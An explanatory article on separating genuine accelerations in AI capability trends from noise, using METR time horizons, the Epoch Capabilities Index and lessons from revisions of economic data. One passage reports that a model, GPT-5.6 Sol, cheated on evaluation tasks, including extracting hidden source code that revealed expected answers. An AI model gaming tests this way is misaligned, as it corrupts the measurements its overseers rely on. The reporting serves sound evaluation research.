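# Telling genuine breaks in AI capability trends from noise in sparse benchmark data

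## What frontier trend data are and what counts as a break

Most forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do begin by giving successive models the same sort of test, plotting each score against the model's release date, and extending a line through the points. The points are few and each is uncertain, so when a new model scores well above the line, it is hard to tell whether progress has sped up and the old line now misleads, or the result is a fluke of measurement and the old line is still the best guide. Economists have long faced the same problem with output, employment and prices, and central banks have developed many statistical methods for it, some of which also apply to AI.

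A forecast from early 2026 shows how the choice arises. METR, a research non-profit, rates AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In mid-January, the best model on METR's list, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, could complete tasks of about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she allowed for signs of a faster recent pace and forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Five weeks later, METR published a figure of about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6.

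The two models came out two and a half months apart. In that time, five hours would have grown to a little over six at the old pace of roughly one doubling every seven months, and to less than eight at one doubling every four months. Taken at face value, 12 hours meant a doubling every two months. But METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with any of these paces.

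In March, Cotra raised her forecast for the end of the year to a time horizon of more than 100 hours. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, since the test had few very long tasks and the human times for many of those were guesses. She was persuaded by cruder evidence that was harder to explain away. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a human more than eight hours, and AI agents elsewhere had written a C compiler and ported a large game. With ten months left, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half the time on 24-hour tasks in December.

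In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements using a set of tasks that included much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a human about one working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Forty hours is well above the January median and well below the March figure, and at that pace the length would grow by only about a third in the six weeks left in the year. Cotra was right to raise the forecast, but apparently raised it too much.

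### The frontier series and the time horizon

A *frontier series* consists of the models that each set a new best score when they were released, plotted by release date. Forecasters fit trend lines to these models and leave out the rest because they want to know what the best systems can do. This leaves fewer data points: by January 2026, METR had estimates for 33 models, of which 17 were state of the art at release. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, it re-estimated 14 models, 11 of them state of the art. Keeping only record scores probably also puts the series slightly above the true frontier, because a model that scores too high by chance can enter it, while one that scores too low may be left out.

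METR's scale is the *time horizon*, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced. It is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. To measure it, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times; where it has no usable human run, it relies on estimates. The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

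p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the human time for that task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The fit supplies h and β for each model. The time horizon is h, since at t = h the bracket is zero and p is one half. β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. For example, with natural logarithms, an h of 10 hours and a β of 0.86 give 80% success on two-hour tasks and 20% on fifty-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so this steepness is realistic.

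Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do, so a ten-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for ten hours. A model's chance of success also varies across tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

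On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, the frontier horizons fall close to a straight line, so their *doubling time*, the time they take to double, is roughly constant. Kwa and colleagues estimate it at 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that the exponential growth is an empirical finding, because release dates play no part in estimating the horizons.

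Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI models, so raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend line could therefore have bent upward as the frontier crossed the 2-to-30-minute range, even if underlying ability was growing at a steady rate.

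The slope of the trend is more reliable than any single point. If METR's tasks of a given length happen to be easy, every model's horizon rises together and the slope barely changes, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any one model's figure. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports this view. It carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

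The slope depends on the starting date. On its larger set of tasks, METR gets a doubling time of 196 days starting from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Choosing a starting date therefore means taking a view on when the trend changed. The shorter doubling times fit evidence from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, of a speed-up since 2024 on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics.

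These differences compound, because a doubling time of T months multiplies the horizon by 2^(m/T) over m months. A seven-month doubling time gives a factor of about 3.3 in one year and 11 in two, while a four-month doubling time gives 8 and 64. Starting from five hours, the horizon reaches about 16 hours after one year and 54 after two at the slower rate, compared with 40 and 320 at the faster rate. In working weeks, the two-year figures are a little more than one and eight.

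### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons cover software tasks, and METR's set of tasks stops discriminating once models can do nearly all of them. Epoch AI built the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) to get round that limit. It gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI estimates jointly from many benchmarks, as standard tests of AI models are known. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula:

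score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model scores 50%. The benchmark's slope, α, sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes D. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, a frontier model with a capability of 2.5 scores 50%. If frontier capability rises by about 0.55 units a year, as Ho and colleagues found, the frontier model would score 84% a year later, 96% after two years and 99% after three. The score gains 34 points, then 12, then 3, even though capability grows by the same amount each year. A forecaster who drew a line through the raw scores would wrongly report that capability growth had slowed.

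No model has been tested on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They fit C, D and α together, choosing the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. Models with scores on several benchmarks make it possible to put those benchmarks on a common scale. That scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers fix WinoGrande at difficulty 0 and slope 1. The public index, which according to Epoch AI now draws on 41 benchmarks, uses an easier-to-read scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

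Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful. When the index came out, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Steady progress therefore appears as a straight line on the ECI chart and a constant doubling time on METR's. The index assumes that one number can represent a model's ability. GPT-6 Astra took first place with 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but it scored 170 on the mathematics version and 164 on the software version, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A new overall record may therefore largely reflect strength in one subject.

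### Outlier, level shift and slope change

In a hypothetical frontier series, a new model appears every three months and the horizon doubles every six. In month 12, the horizon is 4 hours. The trend line predicts 5.7 hours for month 15, but the model released that month scores 8 hours.

This result may be an *outlier*, a single departure from the trend caused by measurement error or an unusual model, with no lasting effect. It may be a *level shift*, a one-off jump after which progress continues at the old rate, as might happen if developers found one good trick that all later models inherited. Or it may be the start of a *slope change*, a lasting change in the rate of progress. A *break* is a level shift or a slope change. The table shows the horizon, in hours, under each reading.

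| Month | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old line | 4 | 5.7 | 8 | 11.3 | 16 |
| Outlier | 4 | 8 | 8 | 11.3 | 16 |
| Level shift | 4 | 8 | 11.3 | 16 | 22.6 |
| Slope change | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

In month 15 the three readings give identical histories, so no statistical method can tell them apart from the series alone. Yet their forecasts for a year later are very different, at about 23 hours for the outlier, 32 for the level shift and 128 for the slope change. Any reason to prefer one reading at that point must come from other evidence, such as how noisy the test is or what other tests show.

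The three readings become easier to tell apart over time, but slowly. In month 18 they predict 8, 11.3 and 16 hours, all within a factor of two, and the error bars on METR's horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, as one of the time-horizon paper's main authors wrote for METR. By month 24 the slope change is unmistakable, but the outlier and the level shift still differ by only a factor of 1.4. Confusing those two matters less, because a level shift of this size only brings every later milestone forward by three months.

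Counting only records can also make a return to the old trend look like a slowdown. If the 8-hour result was an outlier, the month-18 model only equals the record, so it does not enter the frontier series. The chart then shows no new point until month 21.

Measurement error can also be far larger than the half-doubling in this example. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR dropped the cheating runs and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A forecaster could have seen no break in the trend or a very large one, depending on which figure they used, and METR regarded none of the three as a robust measurement.

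### The comparison with central banks

A central bank sets interest rates using monthly figures for employment, output and prices. Statistical offices publish many of these figures early, from incomplete data, and revise them for months or years. The bank cannot wait for the final figures, so it risks changing rates unnecessarily in response to a blip or reacting late to a real turning point.

Anyone who plans around AI capability also has to work with data that get revised. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, which changed the slope of the trend as well as the individual estimates. ECI scores also change, because each refit uses all the data at once. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 166. A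 refit may explain the difference, which is as large as the gap between first and second place in Lee's ranking.

AI capability data differ from economic data in quantity and origin. The monthly count of American payroll jobs goes back to 1939, which makes more than a thousand evenly spaced observations, and a statistical office collects them whether the figures are good or bad. METR's chart includes only three models from before 2023, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and later models arrive anywhere from weeks to many months apart. Economists can check a method against a dozen past recessions, whereas the AI series contain only one or two suspected breaks, which researchers still dispute.

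Frontier trend data depend on which models companies release, when they release them, and which benchmarks they report. Companies may report the benchmarks that flatter them, a bias that Epoch AI tries to reduce by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. METR lacks the capacity to test every model and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable ones. In the spring of 2026, the list lacked Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. A gap in the frontier series can therefore mean either that no better model existed or that nobody had measured one.

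## How uncertain a single benchmark result is

METR bases each time horizon on roughly a thousand attempts at 228 tasks. The estimate for a leading model can still easily be wrong by a factor of two, because most of the attempts carry almost no information about the model's limit.

### From task attempts to a time horizon

In the first half of 2026, METR's task set contained 66 very short software tasks, 157 tasks of up to about 30 hours from a collection called HCAST, and five long machine-learning research tasks from a benchmark called RE-Bench. These tasks fall into 79 *families* of similar tasks. To test a new model, METR first tries it on a small development set and chooses a *scaffold*, the program that gives the model its tools and passes the results back to it. METR then runs the model six separate times on each task, limiting the time and the amount of text the model may produce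 in each run. Reviewers check for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the test, and every run counts as either a success or a failure.

METR then fits the logistic curve that makes those successes and failures most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so 16 tasks from one family count as much as four unrelated ones. The fitted h is the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of roughly 0.6.

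The confidence interval comes from a *hierarchical bootstrap*, which estimates how much a result would vary with different data by resampling the existing data. METR draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Within each chosen family it draws tasks the same way, and within each task it draws attempts. It then refits the curve, repeats the procedure many times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

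Resampling the runs as if they were unrelated would give an interval that is much too narrow, because a model that solves a task once usually solves it every time. Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs gave the same result in 83% of model-task pairs, whereas independent runs would have done so in about 60%. If the correlation between runs were 0.8, six runs would carry as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

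METR published these estimates for four leading models between December 2025 and June 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h | 8 |

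The last row comes from eWeek's July 2026 article on METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. All four intervals include a horizon of ten hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans about 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors wrote for METR that they had no idea whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

### Too few long tasks

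A run is most informative when its outcome is most uncertain. Under the logistic curve, the information it gives about the horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and only 0.02 when p is 98%. Opus 4.6 succeeded about 98% of the time on the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes, so together those tasks help locate its horizon about as much as six or seven twelve-hour tasks, on which its chance of success is about 50%.

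In late 2025 the AI researcher Shashwat Goel published a critique centred on how few tasks METR had at the lengths that mattered most. The horizons of the leading models rose through the range of one to four hours that year, but only 14 of the roughly 170 tasks in METR's first set were in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when METR introduced the measure, succeeded on about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every attempt at the six tasks of two to four hours, which lowered the curve. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and Goel suspected that Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in that field for safety reasons. If so, Anthropic's policy on one subject had lowered the model's score for software work in general.

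Goel also argued that developers could easily raise their models' time horizons, even unintentionally. Descriptions of HCAST's tasks were public, so a company could collect training material on the same topics.

METR largely agreed that it had too few tasks. In its January post, METR wrote that the number of tasks had been adequate at first but had become a problem, and it moved to a larger set that month. By its count, the new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five of them have measured human times.

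Alexander Barry addressed the charge of gaming in a research note for METR by recalculating the time horizons without the 34 public tasks. Most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, some up and some down, which is reassuring, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of its advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench, including one task that Opus 4.6 completed every time and Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised them. He took the drop to show how much a few tasks can change an estimate.

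The bootstrap resamples only the tasks METR has, so it leaves out uncertainty about whether those tasks resemble the work a forecaster cares about. That uncertainty can be much larger. When METR measured horizons for visual computer use with the same method, they were 40 to 100 times shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's tasks with measurements of real work inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those measured at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those measured at Google.

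### How much the analysis matters

Barry also varied the analysis itself and compared the effects with the effect of the choice of tasks. The table gives his estimates for the 50% horizons of recent models.

| Source of uncertainty | Size of the effect |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the success curve | up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out public tasks | usually within 5 to 10%; 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
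| Errors in the human times | perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from no change to 60% lower |
| Capping all human times at eight hours | 10 to 15% lower |

The choice of tasks adds the most uncertainty, and the intervals already account for it. The other effects mostly stay within the intervals, but they tend to lower the newest estimates.

One source of uncertainty is the shape of the fitted curve. A logistic curve implies near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fit flatter. Because there are few long tasks to constrain the fit, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, even though its record was strictly better. The 50% and 80% success thresholds can also lead to different conclusions about whether anything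 has changed. Opus 4.5 set a clear record at 50%, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, below the 32 minutes of the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The other reason is that the longest times in any noisy set are likely to be overestimates. Barry found that 80% of individual human attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fell within a factor of four. To estimate the effect, he added more noise to the human times, recorded how the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, but the uncertainty was so large that he warned against relying on the figure.

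Both effects are strongest for the most capable model, whose score is the one that would signal a break. Measured from Opus 4.5's published figure, 12 hours implies a doubling every two months, while 7 hours 38 minutes implies one about every four months. Correcting Opus 4.5's figure as well would shorten the four-month doubling time somewhat. Still, a bias that grows as models approach the test's upper limit can look like an acceleration.

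Goel's more basic objection was that the curve almost guarantees a steady exponential trend. He reproduced the trend from each model's overall success rate, using a constant slope and no information on which tasks the model had solved. METR researchers replied that many other curves give the same trend. Barry's comparison supports this, since the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of only about 1.5 for Opus 4.6, the most sensitive model. Goel's exercise does show that a horizon contains little information beyond the overall success rate. But the steady growth still comes from the models, because the curve doesn't determine when a model will solve the next few tasks.

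When Barry tested curves on families left out of the fit, the one with the same slope for all models predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian improved on it by letting difficulty rise unevenly with human time. This substantially changed the estimates for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. METR calculates those intervals assuming the logistic curve is correct, so they are too narrow if it is wrong.

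### Errors that all models share

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the human times are the weakest part of the measurement. The first set of times came from 286 successful attempts at 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task. METR recruited most of the people through its staff's professional networks and paid them by the hour. It offered bonuses for speed, but only the fastest person on a task could count on gaining from working quickly. On issues from METR's code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the recruits. Witkin concludes that the horizons are inflated and that the graph supports no meaningful conclusions.

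METR did not comment on the article, but much of the criticism matches its own caveats. METR describes a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer who does not know the project, and accepts that top engineers would be faster. Not every error inflates the horizons, since METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, and ErnestScribbler found that including them would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%.

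Errors of this kind affect every model at once. On a logarithmic scale, each measurement has three parts:

log(measured horizon) = log(true horizon) + shared error + the model's own error

Subtracting one model's horizon from another's removes the error they share, so comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than you would expect from the individual intervals. Two intervals can overlap heavily even when one model is clearly better.

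Errors in METR's estimates of human completion time fully cancel out of the trend's slope only if the estimates are off by the same factor at every task length. Suppose they are right for short tasks but double the true time for the longest. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings, so over the whole series the error adds one doubling in 13 and hardly changes the slope. But there are only 3.6 doublings between a one-hour and a twelve-hour horizon, and over that range the same error would account for more than a quarter of the apparent progress.

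The long-run trend can be sound even if a recent speed-up is partly a measurement error. Tom Cunningham of METR has said that METR may be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. Witkin argues that specialists would save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, so a better sample of people would shorten the human times for long tasks and lengthen the estimated doubling time.

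ErnestScribbler's reanalysis settles part of this dispute. Witkin had written that the uncertainty in the human times would be enormous if METR had included it. ErnestScribbler included it, and the intervals widened by 14%. This increase reflects only random error. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time could also be wrong, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

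### When a test runs out of hard tasks

If a model solved every task, the fit would give no finite horizon, because a longer horizon would always fit the results better. A model that solves nearly every task gets a finite estimate, but that estimate depends on a few failures and on the assumed shape of the curve. With a β of 0.6, the curve for Opus 4.6 gives a 37% chance of success on a 30-hour task, about the longest in the set. The rest of the curve's decline and the 66-hour upper end of the model's interval lie beyond METR's longest tasks.

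Once a benchmark is nearly saturated, a score is only a lower bound. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger task set as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it listed the model's time horizon as "at least 16 hours" and noted that measurements above that level were unreliable. Models with true horizons of 20 and 100 hours would have received the same label. A forecaster who entered 16 hours as an ordinary data point could miss an acceleration, or even report a slowdown.

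Scoring decisions also matter far more near a ceiling, as the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. METR (2026) reports detecting more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested on its standard scaffold. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimates probably differed so much because a model near the ceiling has few failures left, so reclassifying some of them removes most of the evidence of a limit to its ability.

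The set of 228 tasks therefore no longer measures the best models. METR's November update restored a finite estimate by adding longer tasks, and it also added tasks that require judgement, which no program can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. On such tasks METR now rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings can still rise a long way, but they are too coarse to give a growth rate, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

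Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the difficulty of longer tasks should keep rising with the time humans need, as it has so far. If difficulty levels off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, time horizons could jump without a matching gain in ability.

### Error bars on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI depends less on any one set of tasks, but it too is least certain at the frontier. The invented benchmark from the previous section, with a slope of 3, shows why. At a score of 50%, one extra percentage point corresponds to 0.013 units of capability, or nine days of progress at 0.55 units a year. At 96%, it corresponds to almost 0.09 units, or two months. A small scoring error, such as one caused by a few faulty questions, therefore shifts the capability estimate six or seven times as much at 96% as at 50%.

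Leading models score near the top of older benchmarks, so most of the information about their abilities has to come from new, difficult ones. Few models have been tested on those, so it is uncertain how difficult the new benchmarks are. Epoch AI says a shortage of benchmarks that span many model releases is the main limit on its study of whether progress has accelerated.

A new model also has few published scores, so its early index score can depend on which results come out first. GPT-6 Astra's results on the mathematics and software versions of the index differ by six points, slightly more than the gap that once corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. An early index score based mainly on mathematics would have been too high, and later software results would have lowered it.

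### What selecting record-setting models does

Luck raises a frontier series more when more models compete for each record. Suppose three models with the same true horizon come out in the same quarter, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. On average, the highest of the three results will be 0.42 doublings too high, or about 34%. With five models, the excess is about 50%. A constant excess doesn't change the slope, but if companies go from releasing three comparable models a quarter to five, the measured frontier rises by about 12% with no real progress.

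Rates of progress calculated from neighbouring records are much less reliable than the records themselves. With the same errors, the difference between two results has a standard deviation of 0.71 doublings. At one doubling every four months, two models released ten weeks apart should differ by about 0.6 doublings, which is less than that standard deviation. Over a year, the expected gain is three doublings, while the noise stays the same.

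Release dates distort the series too. If the horizon is doubling every four months, a model released six weeks after it is finished appears about 23% below the trend line. If companies then shorten this delay, the frontier seems to speed up for a while, though the underlying research is not moving any faster.

Scores can also differ between *checkpoints*, the versions of a model that developers save during training. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) examined a chart of the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which adds internal benchmarks and is not comparable with the public index. Two pairs of entries share release dates, so each pair is probably two checkpoints of the same model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the chart's rate of 29 points a year. That difference is small compared with the errors in time horizons, but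 it matters when two leading models are a point or two apart.

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering, so one model can have several scores on the same benchmark. METR checks whether each model had a large enough token budget, since its score would understate its ability if the budget were too small.

The evidence on how much scaffolds affect scores is mixed. METR tried Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build around their own models, and found no significant advantage over its own scaffolds. But eWeek describes an office-work system called Leni that beat its underlying model by 11 percentage points on a spreadsheet benchmark and by about 15 on a test of general assistants, mostly because of the software around the model. METR also believes that the prompts in a scaffold can influence how often a model cheats.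 When a company releases a new model together with a better scaffold, a jump in the score may therefore come as much from the scaffold as from the model.

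## When published scores are later revised

A model's score can change long after publication without anyone testing the model again. METR and Epoch AI both revise old scores, so the past scores in either series today differ from the ones forecasters saw a year ago. The current series may show breaks that weren't visible then and lack others that looked obvious.

### Jobs and output

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates the number of payroll jobs each month from a survey of about 121,000 businesses and government agencies. *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, describes how BLS later revises these estimates. Only about 55% of the sample has replied when the first estimate comes out, so BLS publishes two revised estimates over the next two months, as the response rate rises above 90%. Once a year it checks the March figure against unemployment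 insurance records, which cover about 97% of the labour force, and spreads the difference over the preceding eleven months. It also re-estimates the seasonal adjustment, which changes the figures for the previous five years.

The correction for March 2025 was unusually large. BLS first estimated it at 911,000 jobs (Axios, 2025). Five months later, BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026) gave the final figure as 898,000. That is about 0.6 per cent of the 159 million jobs in the published total, but with the revision, job growth for 2025 fell from 584,000 to 181,000, and January 2025 went from a gain of 111,000 to a loss of 48,000. A slope depends on the differences between figures, so an error that is small relative to the level can exceed the change from one month to the next.

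These corrections vary a lot in size. None in the previous ten years had exceeded 0.3%, according to BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). The preliminary figure for March 2026 is only 79,000 jobs, according to BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary* (2026), and the final figure is due in February 2027.

Estimates of national output also change substantially after they are published. In *News or Noise?*, Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) studied US figures from the last quarter of 1975 through 1982. The government made four estimates for each quarter, from 15 days before the quarter ended to 75 days after, then revised them every July for three years and again about every five years. Revisions to the growth rate between the estimate made 15 days after the quarter and the final one had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. If the early estimate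 showed no growth, there was an 18% chance that the final one would show growth above 2%.

### News and noise

Mankiw and Shapiro distinguished two reasons why a first estimate might differ from the final one. The first estimate may be the best possible forecast from the data the statistical office had, so that only later data could improve on it. They called such a revision *news*, and nobody can predict it from the first figure. Or the first estimate may be the final figure plus a random measurement error, which the revision removes. This is *noise*, and it is partly predictable, because an unusually high first figure probably contains a positive error and so will probably be revised down.

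Two regressions separate the cases. Let the revision be the final figure minus the first one:

revision = a + b × first figure + error

revision = c + d × final figure + error

If revisions are pure news, a and b are zero and d is positive. If they are pure noise, c and d are zero and b is negative. The size of b is also the share of a surprise that revisions will remove on average. If the measurement error has a quarter of the variance of true growth, b is −0.25/1.25, or −0.2, and a first figure two points above average will later fall by 0.4 points on average.

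The output revisions behaved like news. They were strongly correlated with the later estimates but not significantly with the earlier ones. The exception was a small, partly predictable revision between the 45-day and 75-day estimates. Growth rates also varied more in each successive estimate, as expected if the early ones were good forecasts, because a good forecast varies less than the thing it forecasts. Interest rates and stock returns did not help to predict the revisions. But Mankiw and Shapiro warned that their tests had little power because the sample covered only 29 quarters.

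The Cleveland Fed found that past annual corrections to payroll figures help predict later ones, although its break tests gave no sign that the pattern of revisions had changed since 1980.

If revisions are news, the latest figure is the best guess and only the error bars need widening. If they are noise, a forecaster should move each new figure part of the way towards the trend.

### Keeping the data as they stood

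To study what forecasters could have known, economists need the figures that were available at the time. Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, call the information available on a particular date a *vintage*. Their archive has a vintage for the middle of every quarter since November 1965. The August 1968 vintage, for example, contains output from 1947 to the second quarter of 1968, as official publications reported it at the time.

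Each vintage in the Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* includes only the observations its compilers knew were available by that vintage's date. The collection took eight years and was laborious because many old publications gave revised figures without saying when the revision had come out. The Philadelphia Fed still updates the archive, and for some variables it also offers the first, second and third releases as separate series.

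Some of the differences between vintages are large. The 1995 vintage shows US business investment growing by 5.7% a year in the first half of the 1990s, while the 1999 vintage shows 2.7%. Much of the fall came from a change in how the government added up goods whose relative prices change, which had a particularly strong effect on computers.

Revisions can make a past decision look better or worse than it did on the data available at the time. Athanasios Orphanides showed this in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (2001), using the Taylor rule, a formula that sets a central bank's interest rate from inflation and the output gap, which is the difference between actual output and the output the economy can sustain. Estimates of the gap change considerably in later years. The rule usually gives the gap a weight of one half, so a two-point revision changes the recommended rate by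 one point. Orphanides found that the rule's recommendations based on the original data differed considerably from those based on revised data. An economist who uses the revised data may accuse the central bank of departing from a rule that it followed on the data it had.

### When METR changed its tasks

METR's move in January 2026 from its first set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.0, to the larger Time Horizon 1.1 changed earlier scores in a similar way. The 50% horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. With no new model involved, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, so estimated annual growth rose from a factor of 4.6 to a factor of 6.9.

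A line through two models, the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, shows how this happened. Even the smaller of the GPT-4 cuts, combined with GPT-5's rise, multiplies the ratio between their scores by 2.4, which adds 1.25 doublings. The models are about 29 months apart, enough for 5.3 doublings at the old rate. With 6.6 doublings in the same period, the doubling time is about 134 days, close to METR's figure from all the models.

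Cotra's mid-January forecast was close to the trend in the data published at the time, but the revision also makes it look as if she ignored the trend. Extending the trend since 2023 from Opus 4.5's horizon gave about 26 hours at the end of 2026, and her median was 24. The same calculation on the data METR published two weeks later gives about 45 hours, which is much closer to the working-week horizon that the best models had reached by November.

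Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tested whether the new tasks had shifted the scale or stretched it. Costa took seven models with scores on both sets and fitted a line on a logarithmic scale:

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon) + error

If β is 1, every horizon changes by the same factor and the doubling time stays the same. Costa estimated β at 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that estimate, one doubling on the old tasks corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones, which would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 137. That is most of the fall that METR reported, but it is not independent confirmation because the estimate comes from METR's own scores.

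This is the first of Mankiw and Shapiro's regressions in another form. Subtracting the old horizon from both sides leaves the revision on the left and makes the slope b equal to β − 1, or 0.206. The revision was therefore predictable from the first score, but in the opposite direction from noise, with high scores revised up and low scores revised down.

The evidence for a stretch is thin. Costa's design had an 80% chance of detecting a stretch only if the stretch was about 25% or more, and the lower end of the interval for the slope is barely above 1. Leaving out one model at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. Costa's method also treats the old scores as exact. Errors in those scores tend to lower the estimated slope, so the true stretch could be larger. The test doesn't show which set of tasks is closer to the truth, though the newer set has more long tasks, which is a reason to prefer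 it for recent models.

Costa calculates that METR would need about 31 models with scores on both sets to detect a 10% stretch, if their scores were as noisy and as closely spaced as those of these seven. With twice the spread of horizons, about ten models would be enough, so Costa recommends deliberately choosing the common models from across the whole range of old scores.

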